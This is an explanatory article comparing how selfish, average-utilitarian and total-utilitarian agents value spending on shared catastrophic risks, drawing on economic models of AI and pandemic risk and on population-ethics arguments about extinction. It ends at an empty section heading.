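# How selfish, average-utilitarian and total-utilitarian agents differ in their incentives to reduce shared catastrophic risks

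## What are the three rules, and what choice does a shared catastrophe pose?

A shared catastrophic risk threatens many people or many countries at once. Examples include nuclear war, pandemics, large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. How much an agent should spend on reducing such a risk depends both on facts, such as how likely the disaster is and how much a given measure would help, and on what the agent wants. Two governments with identical forecasts can disagree about whether an asteroid survey is worth its price because one counts only the benefit to its own citizens and the other counts the benefit to everybody.

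An aggregation rule turns the welfare of individuals into one number, which the agent tries to maximize. A selfish agent counts only its own welfare. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, and an average utilitarian divides that sum by the number of people.

### Welfare and the three rules

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. In *Population Ethics*, Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) apply the word to a whole life rather than a moment in it, and they use "population" to mean all the people who ever live. A life with zero welfare is neutral, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living. Numerical units are a simplification, since nobody can measure welfare this exactly.

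Write w_i for the welfare of individual i, Σw for the sum of everyone's welfare, and N for the number of people who ever live. The three agents then maximise:

- selfish agent: w_i
- total utilitarian: Σw
- average utilitarian: Σw/N

Chappell and colleagues compare a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Both contain 1,000 units of welfare, so a total utilitarian is indifferent between them. An average utilitarian prefers the smaller world.

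Each utilitarian rule has a simple rationale. On the total rule an extra life worth living always makes the outcome better, and by the same amount however many people there already are, as Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains. The case for averaging that the economist David Friedman recounts comes from John Harsanyi. Someone who had to choose a society without knowing whose life in it they would lead would face an equal chance of being anyone, and would do best, in expectation, where average welfare is highest. (This lottery takes for granted that the chooser will be somebody. People who never exist hold no ticket.)

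### Whose welfare counts, and how to combine it

The contrast between selfish, average and total agents mixes two questions. The first is whose welfare counts, which could be the agent's own, its compatriots', that of everyone now alive, or that of everyone who will ever live. The second is how to combine the welfare of those who count, for example by adding or averaging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists classic utilitarianism's answers to these questions ("universal" and "total") as distinct claims, and notes that most pairs of claims on its list are logically independent. So a government can care only about its own citizens and still have to decide whether it wants more of them or better-off ones.

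The choice between adding and averaging hardly arises for a single selfish person, because only one person's welfare counts. But selfish agents can hold the same principle and still want different things. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who live in different places and both believe in "my country right or wrong". Selfish agents likewise each want the gains for themselves, whereas two total utilitarians rank every outcome alike, as do two average utilitarians. Armstrong adds that selfishness is harder to define than altruism, since even a selfish agent cares about its own future self and has to decide who counts as that self. The answer is usually obvious for people but less so for states.

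### Expected value

An agent deciding whether to spend on reducing a risk doesn't know whether the disaster will happen. The standard approach is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A selfish agent does this with their own welfare, w_i, and a total utilitarian with the sum of everyone's welfare, Σw. An average utilitarian calculates the average welfare within each outcome before weighting it by that outcome's probability.

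An agent that maximises expected welfare is risk neutral. It is indifferent between a certain 190 units of welfare and a gamble with a 90% chance of 200 and a 10% chance of 100. Risk neutrality is a substantive assumption because, as Mogensen points out, decision theory requires agents to maximise expected utility, which measures strength of preference and need not rise linearly with welfare. The calculations below assume risk neutrality so that any difference between the agents comes from the aggregation rule rather than their attitudes to risk.

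### Ten states and one risk

In an example constructed for this reference, ten states of equal size each have welfare 200. They face a 10% risk of a disaster that would cut each state's welfare to 100 without changing the population. One state can give up 3 units of its own welfare to lower the risk to 9% for all ten.

If that state is selfish, it refuses to pay. Without the payment, it expects 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190. With the payment, it expects 0.91 × 200 + 0.09 × 100 = 191, minus the 3 units it spent, which leaves 188.

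A total utilitarian state starts from an expected total of 1,900. Paying raises this to 10 × 191 − 3 = 1,907, so it pays. An average utilitarian state divides both totals by ten. Paying raises the average from 190 to 190.7, so it pays too.

Everyone here agrees about the danger and about what the money would do. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1 unit to each state. The selfish state sets its single unit against a cost of 3, while the utilitarian states set all ten units against it. A selfish state would therefore pay at most 1 unit for the measure and a utilitarian state of either kind up to 10. (Each selfish state would also be glad to see another one pay, which is free-riding.)

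The two utilitarian states agreed because the average is Σw/N, and dividing by N only changes the scale if N is the same in every outcome that might occur. The option with the higher expected sum then also has the higher expected average. Chappell and colleagues state the general result that the two views always agree in ranking outcomes that contain the same number of individuals. The individuals themselves can be different. So if an average and a total utilitarian disagree about a disaster that doesn't affect population size, they must disagree about the facts.

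### Mitigation and preparation

The payment in the example is mitigation, meaning spending that lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The state could instead have spent the money on preparation, which helps during or after the dangerous period.

Economists have made a similar distinction since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated "self-protection", which makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", which makes it smaller. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply this distinction to whole countries, using the example of an island that floods every other year if it has no dikes. Dikes 6 feet high reduce this to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet high to one year in eleven, but each flood is as damaging as before. The island can also insure itself by storing food. If it floods one year in six, it can store a fifth of a pound in each of the five dry years to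 have a pound in the wet one. With the higher dikes, it needs to store only a tenth of a pound a year, so more protection reduces the yearly burden of insurance. Ihori and McGuire argue that governments which manage the two separately overlook this benefit and spend too little on protection, or, in some of their models, nothing at all.

The vocabulary varies between fields. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines mitigation, in its *Definition* of the term, as lessening the harm a hazard does, which is closer to self-insurance. The same entry notes that climate policy uses the word for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Mitigation as used here is closer to UNDRR's *Definition* of prevention, whose examples include embankments that eliminate flood risk. Preparation overlaps with "preparedness", which PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* defines as the capacity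 to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, gives food security as an example of preparation.

Whether a measure counts as preparation or mitigation depends on the event being considered. Food stores are preparation for a nuclear war because they do nothing to prevent it. If they keep alive some people who would otherwise have starved, they also mitigate the risk of extinction by making it less likely. Stores that only make life easier for survivors have no value if nobody survives.

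The distinction doesn't change the results in the ten-state example. If the 3 units buy stores that would raise every state's welfare in the disaster from 100 to 110, each state gains a 10% chance of 10 extra units. That is worth 1 unit to each state, the same as the cut in risk, so the three results are again 188, 1,907 and 190.7.

### When the catastrophe also prevents future people

A catastrophe can harm living people and prevent others from ever existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how far the public distinguishes between these effects, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The step from no catastrophe to 80% adds more deaths than the step from 80% to 100%, but only the second step prevents all future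 generations from existing.

Among the 213 British participants in the basic version who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the last step to be the greater. The share was 50% in a group prompted to think about long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to a far better world. In another version, people lost the ability to have children instead of dying, which removes much of the immediate harm but keeps the loss of future people. The share in that version was 47%, but in an American sample it was 29%, not clearly above the 19% in the American basic version. The answers depend heavily on the framing, so the results are better evidence that the two harms are distinct than of how much the public thinks each one matters.

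This case adds future people to the ten states. Without a disaster, 90 more populations, each the size of one state, will live in the future. If the disaster strikes, the ten existing populations live out their lives at welfare 100 and nobody comes after them. One state can again give up 3 units to lower the risk from 10% to 9%.

Suppose first that the future populations would have welfare 200, like the present ones. Contributing to risk reduction raises the expected total from 18,100 to 18,287 and the expected average from 190 to about 190.95, so both utilitarian states contribute.

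Suppose instead that the future populations would have welfare 90, so their lives would be well worth living. The total is 10 × 200 + 90 × 90 = 10,100 without the disaster and 1,000 with it, so the expected total starts at 9,190. Paying raises it to 9,278, and the total utilitarian state pays. The average is 10,100/100 = 101 without the disaster and 100 with it. An average utilitarian considers these two worlds almost equally good, because the future people pull the average down. Paying makes the better world 1 percentage point more likely, which adds only 0.01 to the expected average, but the cost lowers it by about 0.05. The expected average would fall from 100.9 to about 100.86, so the average utilitarian state refuses to pay.

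The highest price at which each kind of state would still buy the cut in risk, leaving aside what it could afford, shows how far apart the rules have moved:

| Case | Selfish | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten present populations only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 future populations at welfare 200 | 1 | 190 | about 55 |
| 90 future populations at welfare 90 | 1 | 91 | about 0.55 |

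In the last row, the average utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare, would pay less for safety than the selfish state, which counts only its present citizens, so caring about everyone does not by itself make an agent more willing to pay for safety.

Mitigation and preparation are also no longer interchangeable. In the last case, the stores that raise welfare in the disaster from 100 to 110 would raise the expected total only from 9,190 to 9,197, far less than cutting the risk would, because they do not restore any of the missing populations. They would raise the expected average from 100.9 to about 101.84. An average utilitarian state would therefore buy the stores and not cut the risk, while a total utilitarian state that could do only one would cut the risk.

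These figures leave out the background population, which is everyone whose existence and welfare the choice does not affect, including everyone who has already died. Leaving them out doesn't change the total utilitarian's choice, because the total rule is additive in the sense used in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020). Each life contributes its own amount to the value of the world, so unaffected lives add the same sum to both sides of the comparison. The average rule is not additive, so the background population can change the average utilitarian's choice. If 900 past populations with welfare 50 are added to the last case, the average utilitarian state does pay, because future lives at 90 now raise the average.

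The selfish state's answer also depends on whom it counts as its own. So far it has counted only its present citizens. Suppose that nine of the 90 future populations, at welfare 90, would be its descendants and that it also cares about them. If it adds up its members' welfare, the cut in risk is worth 9.1 units to it, so it gives up the 3 units. If it averages their welfare, it refuses.

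## How much would selfish people pay to avert a catastrophe that could kill them?

The ten states faced a disaster that would only halve their welfare, but many catastrophes would kill the people deciding what to spend on prevention. Governments already have a standard way to put a price on a small chance of death. When economists apply it to a risk that threatens everyone, they estimate that even people who care only about themselves would pay very large amounts to reduce that risk.

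### The price of a small risk of death

People regularly pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, for example by buying a safer car. Economists use such payments to calculate the "value of a statistical life". Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much money anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

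In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value US agencies place on an average American's life, which is $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But the payment protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people can spread it out. If the danger will come at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that the payment is equivalent to 5–10% of income a year.

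He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he had found that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths, assuming the disease would kill 0.44% of people.

### Jones's model

The $100,000 is what someone would pay to remove a 1% risk completely. Real measures remove only part of a risk, and some achieve nothing, so Jones builds a model that includes how effective the spending is. He applies it to the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, but notes that it also fits asteroids or climate change.

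One representative person stands for everyone. Over a first period of about ten years, this person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens, and kills everyone, or never happens at all. Its probability is δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the welfare that consumption brings now, V is the welfare of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β discounts V because it comes later. This is an expected value, as described earlier, with death counted as zero. It leaves out other people's deaths and future generations.

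At the best level of spending, one more dollar costs as much welfare as it brings:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of death that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing them by u′(c)c and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives

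s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

The first factor, η, is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk that remains. The third is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first fills in numbers that he considers low. He supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its size, so η is 0.01. He sets the risk at 1%. American consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. The product is

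0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and a selfish population would therefore spend about 1.8% of GDP on this one risk.

Selfish people would choose this amount jointly. In the model, everyone pays the same share and the risk depends on the total. A single person paying alone would hardly change the risk, so they would have far less reason to pay.

### Why the calibrated answer is much higher

The rough estimate treats effectiveness as a fixed number, but effectiveness depends on how much people are already spending. For a fuller calculation Jones assumes that

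δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people and α sets how quickly their combined spending works. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. A whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years, so Jones reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, since a 40-year-old will have fewer years left by then. He also assumes that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

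With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At that level of spending, effectiveness is 0.275 and remaining life is worth about 103 years of consumption. The remaining risk and the value of remaining life are both smaller than in the rough estimate, but effectiveness is more than 27 times larger. The increase from 1.8% to 15.8% therefore comes entirely from a more optimistic assumption about what safety spending can do. Jones considers this assumption plausible but didn't base it on a measurement.

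He then varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
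| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

People do not always spend more on safety when the spending is more effective. They spend less than in the baseline when a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, because each dollar then buys little safety, and also when it removes 80%, because a smaller budget is then enough to remove most of that risk.

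Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the fraction of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

Jones's January 2025 draft already contained these results. The abstract of the later published chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson (2026) notes in an interview with Jones that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

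These results all depend on an assumed level of risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, and he deliberately uses lower figures, but his model provides no evidence on whether the true figure is 5%, 1% or a thousandth of that. When he lets the initial risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, average spending rises from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP.

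### When selfish people should spend nothing

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would lower welfare on balance. By Jones's approximate test, this is the case if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years until the danger, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured as a fraction of a year's GDP.

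In the baseline case, the test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. With everything else at the baseline, the model's exact condition gives a threshold of about 0.24% for the initial risk. A selfish person who thinks the risk is lower than that, and who accepts Jones's other numbers, has no reason to pay anything.

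Just above the threshold, spending rises steeply. If the first dollar brings 10% more welfare than it costs, the baseline assumption about effectiveness justifies spending about 1% of GDP. This is why fewer than 2% of the simulations give a spending level between zero and 1%. Two selfish people who disagree modestly about the odds of catastrophe, or about what safety research can achieve, can therefore favor very different budgets.

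### The same argument for governments

A government can make this kind of calculation without modelling anyone's lifetime. It estimates how many of its citizens a measure would save, values their lives at the usual rate and compares the total with the cost. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already lead governments to spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

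Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it is the same in every decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population that will stay under 9 billion until 2035. Each American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is then at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1% after allowing for people who will die of other causes first. That is roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

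A programme that removed one thousandth of a risk of this size would save about 3,400 of 340 million Americans in expectation, a benefit of $34 billion at $10 million a life. Shulman and Thornley list candidate programmes such as prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment and safer laboratories.

Their 1% is close to Jones's baseline but doesn't corroborate it. Both figures rest on expert judgement about events that have never happened, and Ord's estimates cover several dangers while Jones's covers one. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because a risk above some low value is often enough to justify acting. That is true of cheap measures with a clear effect, but it is less reassuring when nobody knows what a measure will achieve, since effectiveness matters as much as the size of the risk.

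A government that follows this method is a selfish state that counts only its living citizens. Shulman and Thornley see that as a strength, because many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this premise would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as such a government would, at a price voters would accept.

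### What countries pay now

Spending on asteroid defence is one test of whether people behave as these calculations suggest. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates that without any defence, an asteroid would have a 2.4 in a million chance per year of devastating the United States. She guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a 2022 mission that successfully changed an asteroid's path, have halved this risk at a cost of about $3 billion. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at around $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same horizon.

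If further spending would have kept saving lives at that price, the United States stopped long before the cost of saving a life reached its own stated value of a life. Chevalier calls the figures rough and notes that later spending might have achieved less per dollar, which would narrow the gap, but she doubts it would close it. A 2023 survey found that only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence, so public opposition does not explain the gap.

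One explanation Chevalier considers is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's method has to assume that the two are equally bad. That assumption is harmless for a strictly selfish agent, because a 1% chance of dying is just as bad for that agent whether or not everyone else dies too. Chevalier's other explanations are that the public finds it hard to judge very small probabilities, and that each country relies on others to pay. Either could produce low spending among people who value their own lives at the full $10 million, so the asteroid budget is weak evidence about what selfish people want. It is better evidence that a calculation like Jones's does not predict what governments will do.

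### Adding a little concern for others

Jones also models concern for future people by adding a term for their welfare to V. He gives them modest weight, counting as many future people as are alive today and valuing each one's whole life at twice the remaining life of someone who is 40 now. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Across the simulations, average optimal spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which people should spend nothing falls from 33.1% to 15%.

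Spending has less than doubled even though the value of surviving has roughly tripled, because spending 29.5% of GDP already eliminates 87% of the risk that spending can remove, and each further cut in consumption hurts more. Someone who counted every future generation in full would value future welfare far more, but could not reduce the risk below the 0.5% that Jones assumes no amount of money can remove.

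Jones chose the weight on future people in this calculation himself. An extension of his model instead infers a weight on other people from what countries spend on foreign aid to save strangers' lives. In this version, the agent divides its income between consumption, life-saving aid and safety. It then applies the value of a stranger's life implied by actual aid budgets to the roughly 8 billion people whom a lower risk of extinction would protect. This raises the rough estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

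A small value per stranger is enough to do this because there are so many strangers. There are about 23 people elsewhere for every American, so a US government that valued each foreign life at a little over 4% of an American one would double the total value of the lives it was protecting. The result depends on which aid budgets we count as intended to save lives, since most aid has other purposes.

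Altruism affects what people buy as well as how much they spend. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe. These refuges do little for most people alive today, so they would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only the present generation's safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund them to the extent that present people are willing to pay for humanity's long-term prospects.

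### Accepting a risk in exchange for a longer life

Some dangers, unlike those in the calculations so far, come with a technology that people want, and selfish people may then prefer to take the risk. Jones examined this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

Houlden (2024) explains the simplest version for non-economists in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. Society should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, that ratio is 10. A year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the value reaches 10 after forty years of growth, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%.

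That tolerance depends on extra consumption staying valuable as people get richer. Jones shows that if its value fades faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. The reason is clear from one of the welfare functions Houlden describes, in which a year of life now scores 6 and no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7. Compared with staying at today's standard of living, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Houlden adds that the case for running the AI weakens further, and in some versions disappears, if the economy would have grown anyway.

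If the AI would also halve death rates, Jones finds that even people who get little from extra consumption should accept a risk of about 25%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and people who accept the risk from AI also lower their risk of dying from other causes, such as cancer. The decision-maker in this model is a planner who also counts future generations, so the result does not apply only to selfish agents.

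The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the case for existing people alone. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching the technology carries a probability p of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

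(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. Later in the paper, Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% a year. If we apply that rate to the same choice and assume a constant annual risk of death, the 40 expected years are worth about 18.2 and the 1,400 about 32.6, so the limit falls to about 44%. That is still an enormous risk compared with the one in the spending model, where people would give up 15.8% of GDP to avert a 1% risk.

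The two results are compatible. Jones's spending model assumes that the technology is coming and estimates what people would pay to make it safer, while Bostrom compares having the technology with living without it. A person who expects a long and prosperous life after the launch has more to lose if it goes wrong, and so has reason to spend more on safety. That person also has more to lose by giving up the technology or dying before it arrives.

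Bostrom therefore also considers waiting. Delay gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes meanwhile. The best delay is usually a few years or less unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. It is shorter if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting gains little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it, since researchers can learn most once they have the system itself to study.

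In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future people and that hardly anyone would take such a gamble if asked. The first objection concerns whose welfare should count. Bostrom says he has set future people aside, and he warns at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would need to include other important factors. As for the second objection, people might refuse the gamble because they care about their children or about humanity's survival, in which case they are not the selfish agents of the model. Or they might refuse because they would rather keep the years they have than risk them for many more. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and he models a mild version of this caution, which lengthens the best delay somewhat.

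Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar points when discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One noted that people want happy lives for their children. The answer was that this favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. Another reader doubted that society should decide on the basis of existing people's interests. The answer was that societies usually decide on an even narrower basis, because voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries.

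Selfish people would also disagree among themselves about the launch date. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one, whereas young and healthy people can wait for the risk to fall. Any single date would impose a risk or a delay that some of them would not have chosen. Haggstrom proposes that nobody should launch without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

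## Why does total utilitarianism give extinction so much weight, and when does it not?

The calculations so far have mostly counted benefits to people who are already alive. A total utilitarian also counts everyone who would live later if humanity survived, and on some estimates those people would outnumber the present population by a million to one. This is why many total utilitarians treat extinction as far worse than any other disaster. But that conclusion depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, and some philosophers and economists dispute it even when they accept total utilitarianism for the sake of argument.

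### Parfit's three outcomes

In his original thought experiment, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than the step from peace to 99%. Schubert and colleagues note that he expected most people to disagree.

With 8 billion people alive, the war that kills 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill only 80 million more. But those 80 million could have had descendants. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes Parfit's reason for his ranking, which is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed.

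Under total utilitarianism, the additional loss from extinction compared with the 99% war is the welfare of the last survivors plus that of everyone who would have come after them. The loss from the 99% war compared with peace is the welfare of the 7.92 billion people killed, plus that of any future people the war prevents from existing. Parfit's ranking therefore assumes that the survivors would eventually rebuild the population, so that the 99% war prevents relatively few future lives.

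### Multiplying by the size of the future

The usual way to estimate what a total utilitarian gains, in future welfare, from a lower risk of extinction is

gain = Δp × N × w

where Δp is the fall in the probability of extinction, N is the number of future people if humanity survives, and w is their average welfare. A selfish person's stake is one life, however large N is.

In an influential 2013 estimate of N, Bostrom supposed that one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. This gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If Δp is one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, the expected gain is 10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom called this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. His best-known figure for a future that includes them is 10^52 lives.

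The same multiplication can set limits on dangerous activities. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calculates that, if we count the people who would live over the next billion years, an acceptable risk of destroying the planet is far below 10^−22 per year. The paper calls this tightening of the limit controversial.

### If the future is not good on balance

If future lives would on average be bad, w is negative and preventing extinction lowers the expected total. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses a model with four possible futures to show how much the case for preventing extinction depends on this. The model measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

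| Future | Value | Probability now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other futures become more likely in proportion to their present probabilities. The long happy future gains only about 10^−10 in probability, but this adds a billion units of expected value. The long miserable future gains about 10^−12, which subtracts only 10 million units, so the donation looks excellent.

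If the miserable future were as likely as the happy one, the two would cancel out and the donation would be worth only the million or so units from the mediocre future. If their probabilities were swapped, the donation would do about a billion units of harm. People who think the happy future is more likely usually point to the long rise in human well-being, or plan to improve the future as well as lengthen it. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may not know whether the future will be good on balance. If that ignorance is deep enough, reducing extinction risk becomes less cost-effective than some global health charities.

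Pettigrew's own argument concerns risk aversion, which the calculations here have set aside. A risk-averse total utilitarian gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. With Pettigrew's numbers, if the miserable future gets more than about a hundred times the weight of the happy one, relative to their probabilities, this agent would prefer hastening extinction to preventing it. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the argument's ethical assumptions, but he takes no position.

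### A constant risk in every century

Even if the future would be good, N may be much smaller than Bostrom's estimate because humanity will face other dangers later. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, makes this point with a simple model. Every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

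V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. Our chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century's value, v, plus the expected value of the centuries after it, v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, so the gain is

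fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future we save by removing it. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only one century.

If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, mitigation is less valuable when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a year if the risk is 20%, and 50 years if it is 0.2%.

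We can apply this to Bostrom's example, where a century contains one billion lives. At a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 saves 50 future lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's hundred million. The difference comes entirely from N, because Bostrom uses the 10^16 people who could live if nothing ever went wrong, while the simple model uses the 5 billion we should expect if we get through this century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad points out that to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's scenario, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million in every century.

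Later dangers also weaken the case for real programmes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its size. In one version of their model, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in its own century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme might still be worthwhile, but the best global health charities save a year for about $100.

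A constant extinction risk of r per century has the same effect as discounting. A benefit i centuries from now counts for (1 − r)^i of its value, even to someone who cares equally about every generation. *The Paradox of Doom: Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It* (2025) studies discounting in a model with both individual mortality and extinction risk.

Thorstad then relaxes his assumptions. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f is worth fv/r, so a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Without growth, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth five ninths of a century. Growth makes a larger difference when risk is low. Under quadratic growth,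 a 10% cut in a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000 centuries. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high have less reason than they suppose to give reducing it overwhelming priority.

### What if the danger is temporary?

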